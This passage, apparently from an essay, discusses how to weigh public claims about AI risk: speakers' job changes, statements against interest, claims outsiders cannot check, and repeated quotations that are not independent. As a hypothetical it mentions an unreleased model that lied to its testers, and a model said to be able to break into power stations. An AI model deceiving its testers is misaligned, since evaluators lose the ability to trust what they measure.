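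It helps to know whether a speaker kept the same opinion after changing jobs, as LeCun did when he left Meta. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Coxon's warnings while he still held OpenAI shares, are also more likely to be sincere. For the same reason, a safety campaigner who says a danger is smaller than she had feared deserves extra attention.

A speaker's position should also count for more when others can't check the claim. If an OpenAI employee says that an unreleased model lied to its testers, readers have to rely on him, so it matters a great deal whether he saw the test and what he gains by describing it. His job matters much less if he says that machines cleverer than people would be hard to control, because the arguments are public and people outside the field can judge some of them as well as he can.

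Repetition should count for little. Five articles that quote Hinton contain one opinion, and so do three newspapers that copied the same sentence from a fourth. Ten employees at different companies who reached the same conclusion independently would be much better evidence, though outsiders can rarely tell whether they were independent.

Suppose Ng is right about one chief executive, who wants a law that would ruin his competitors and so warns that his new model can break into power stations. His warning is then poor evidence that he is afraid, but the model may still be able to do what he says. Somebody who doesn't work for him could find out by testing it.
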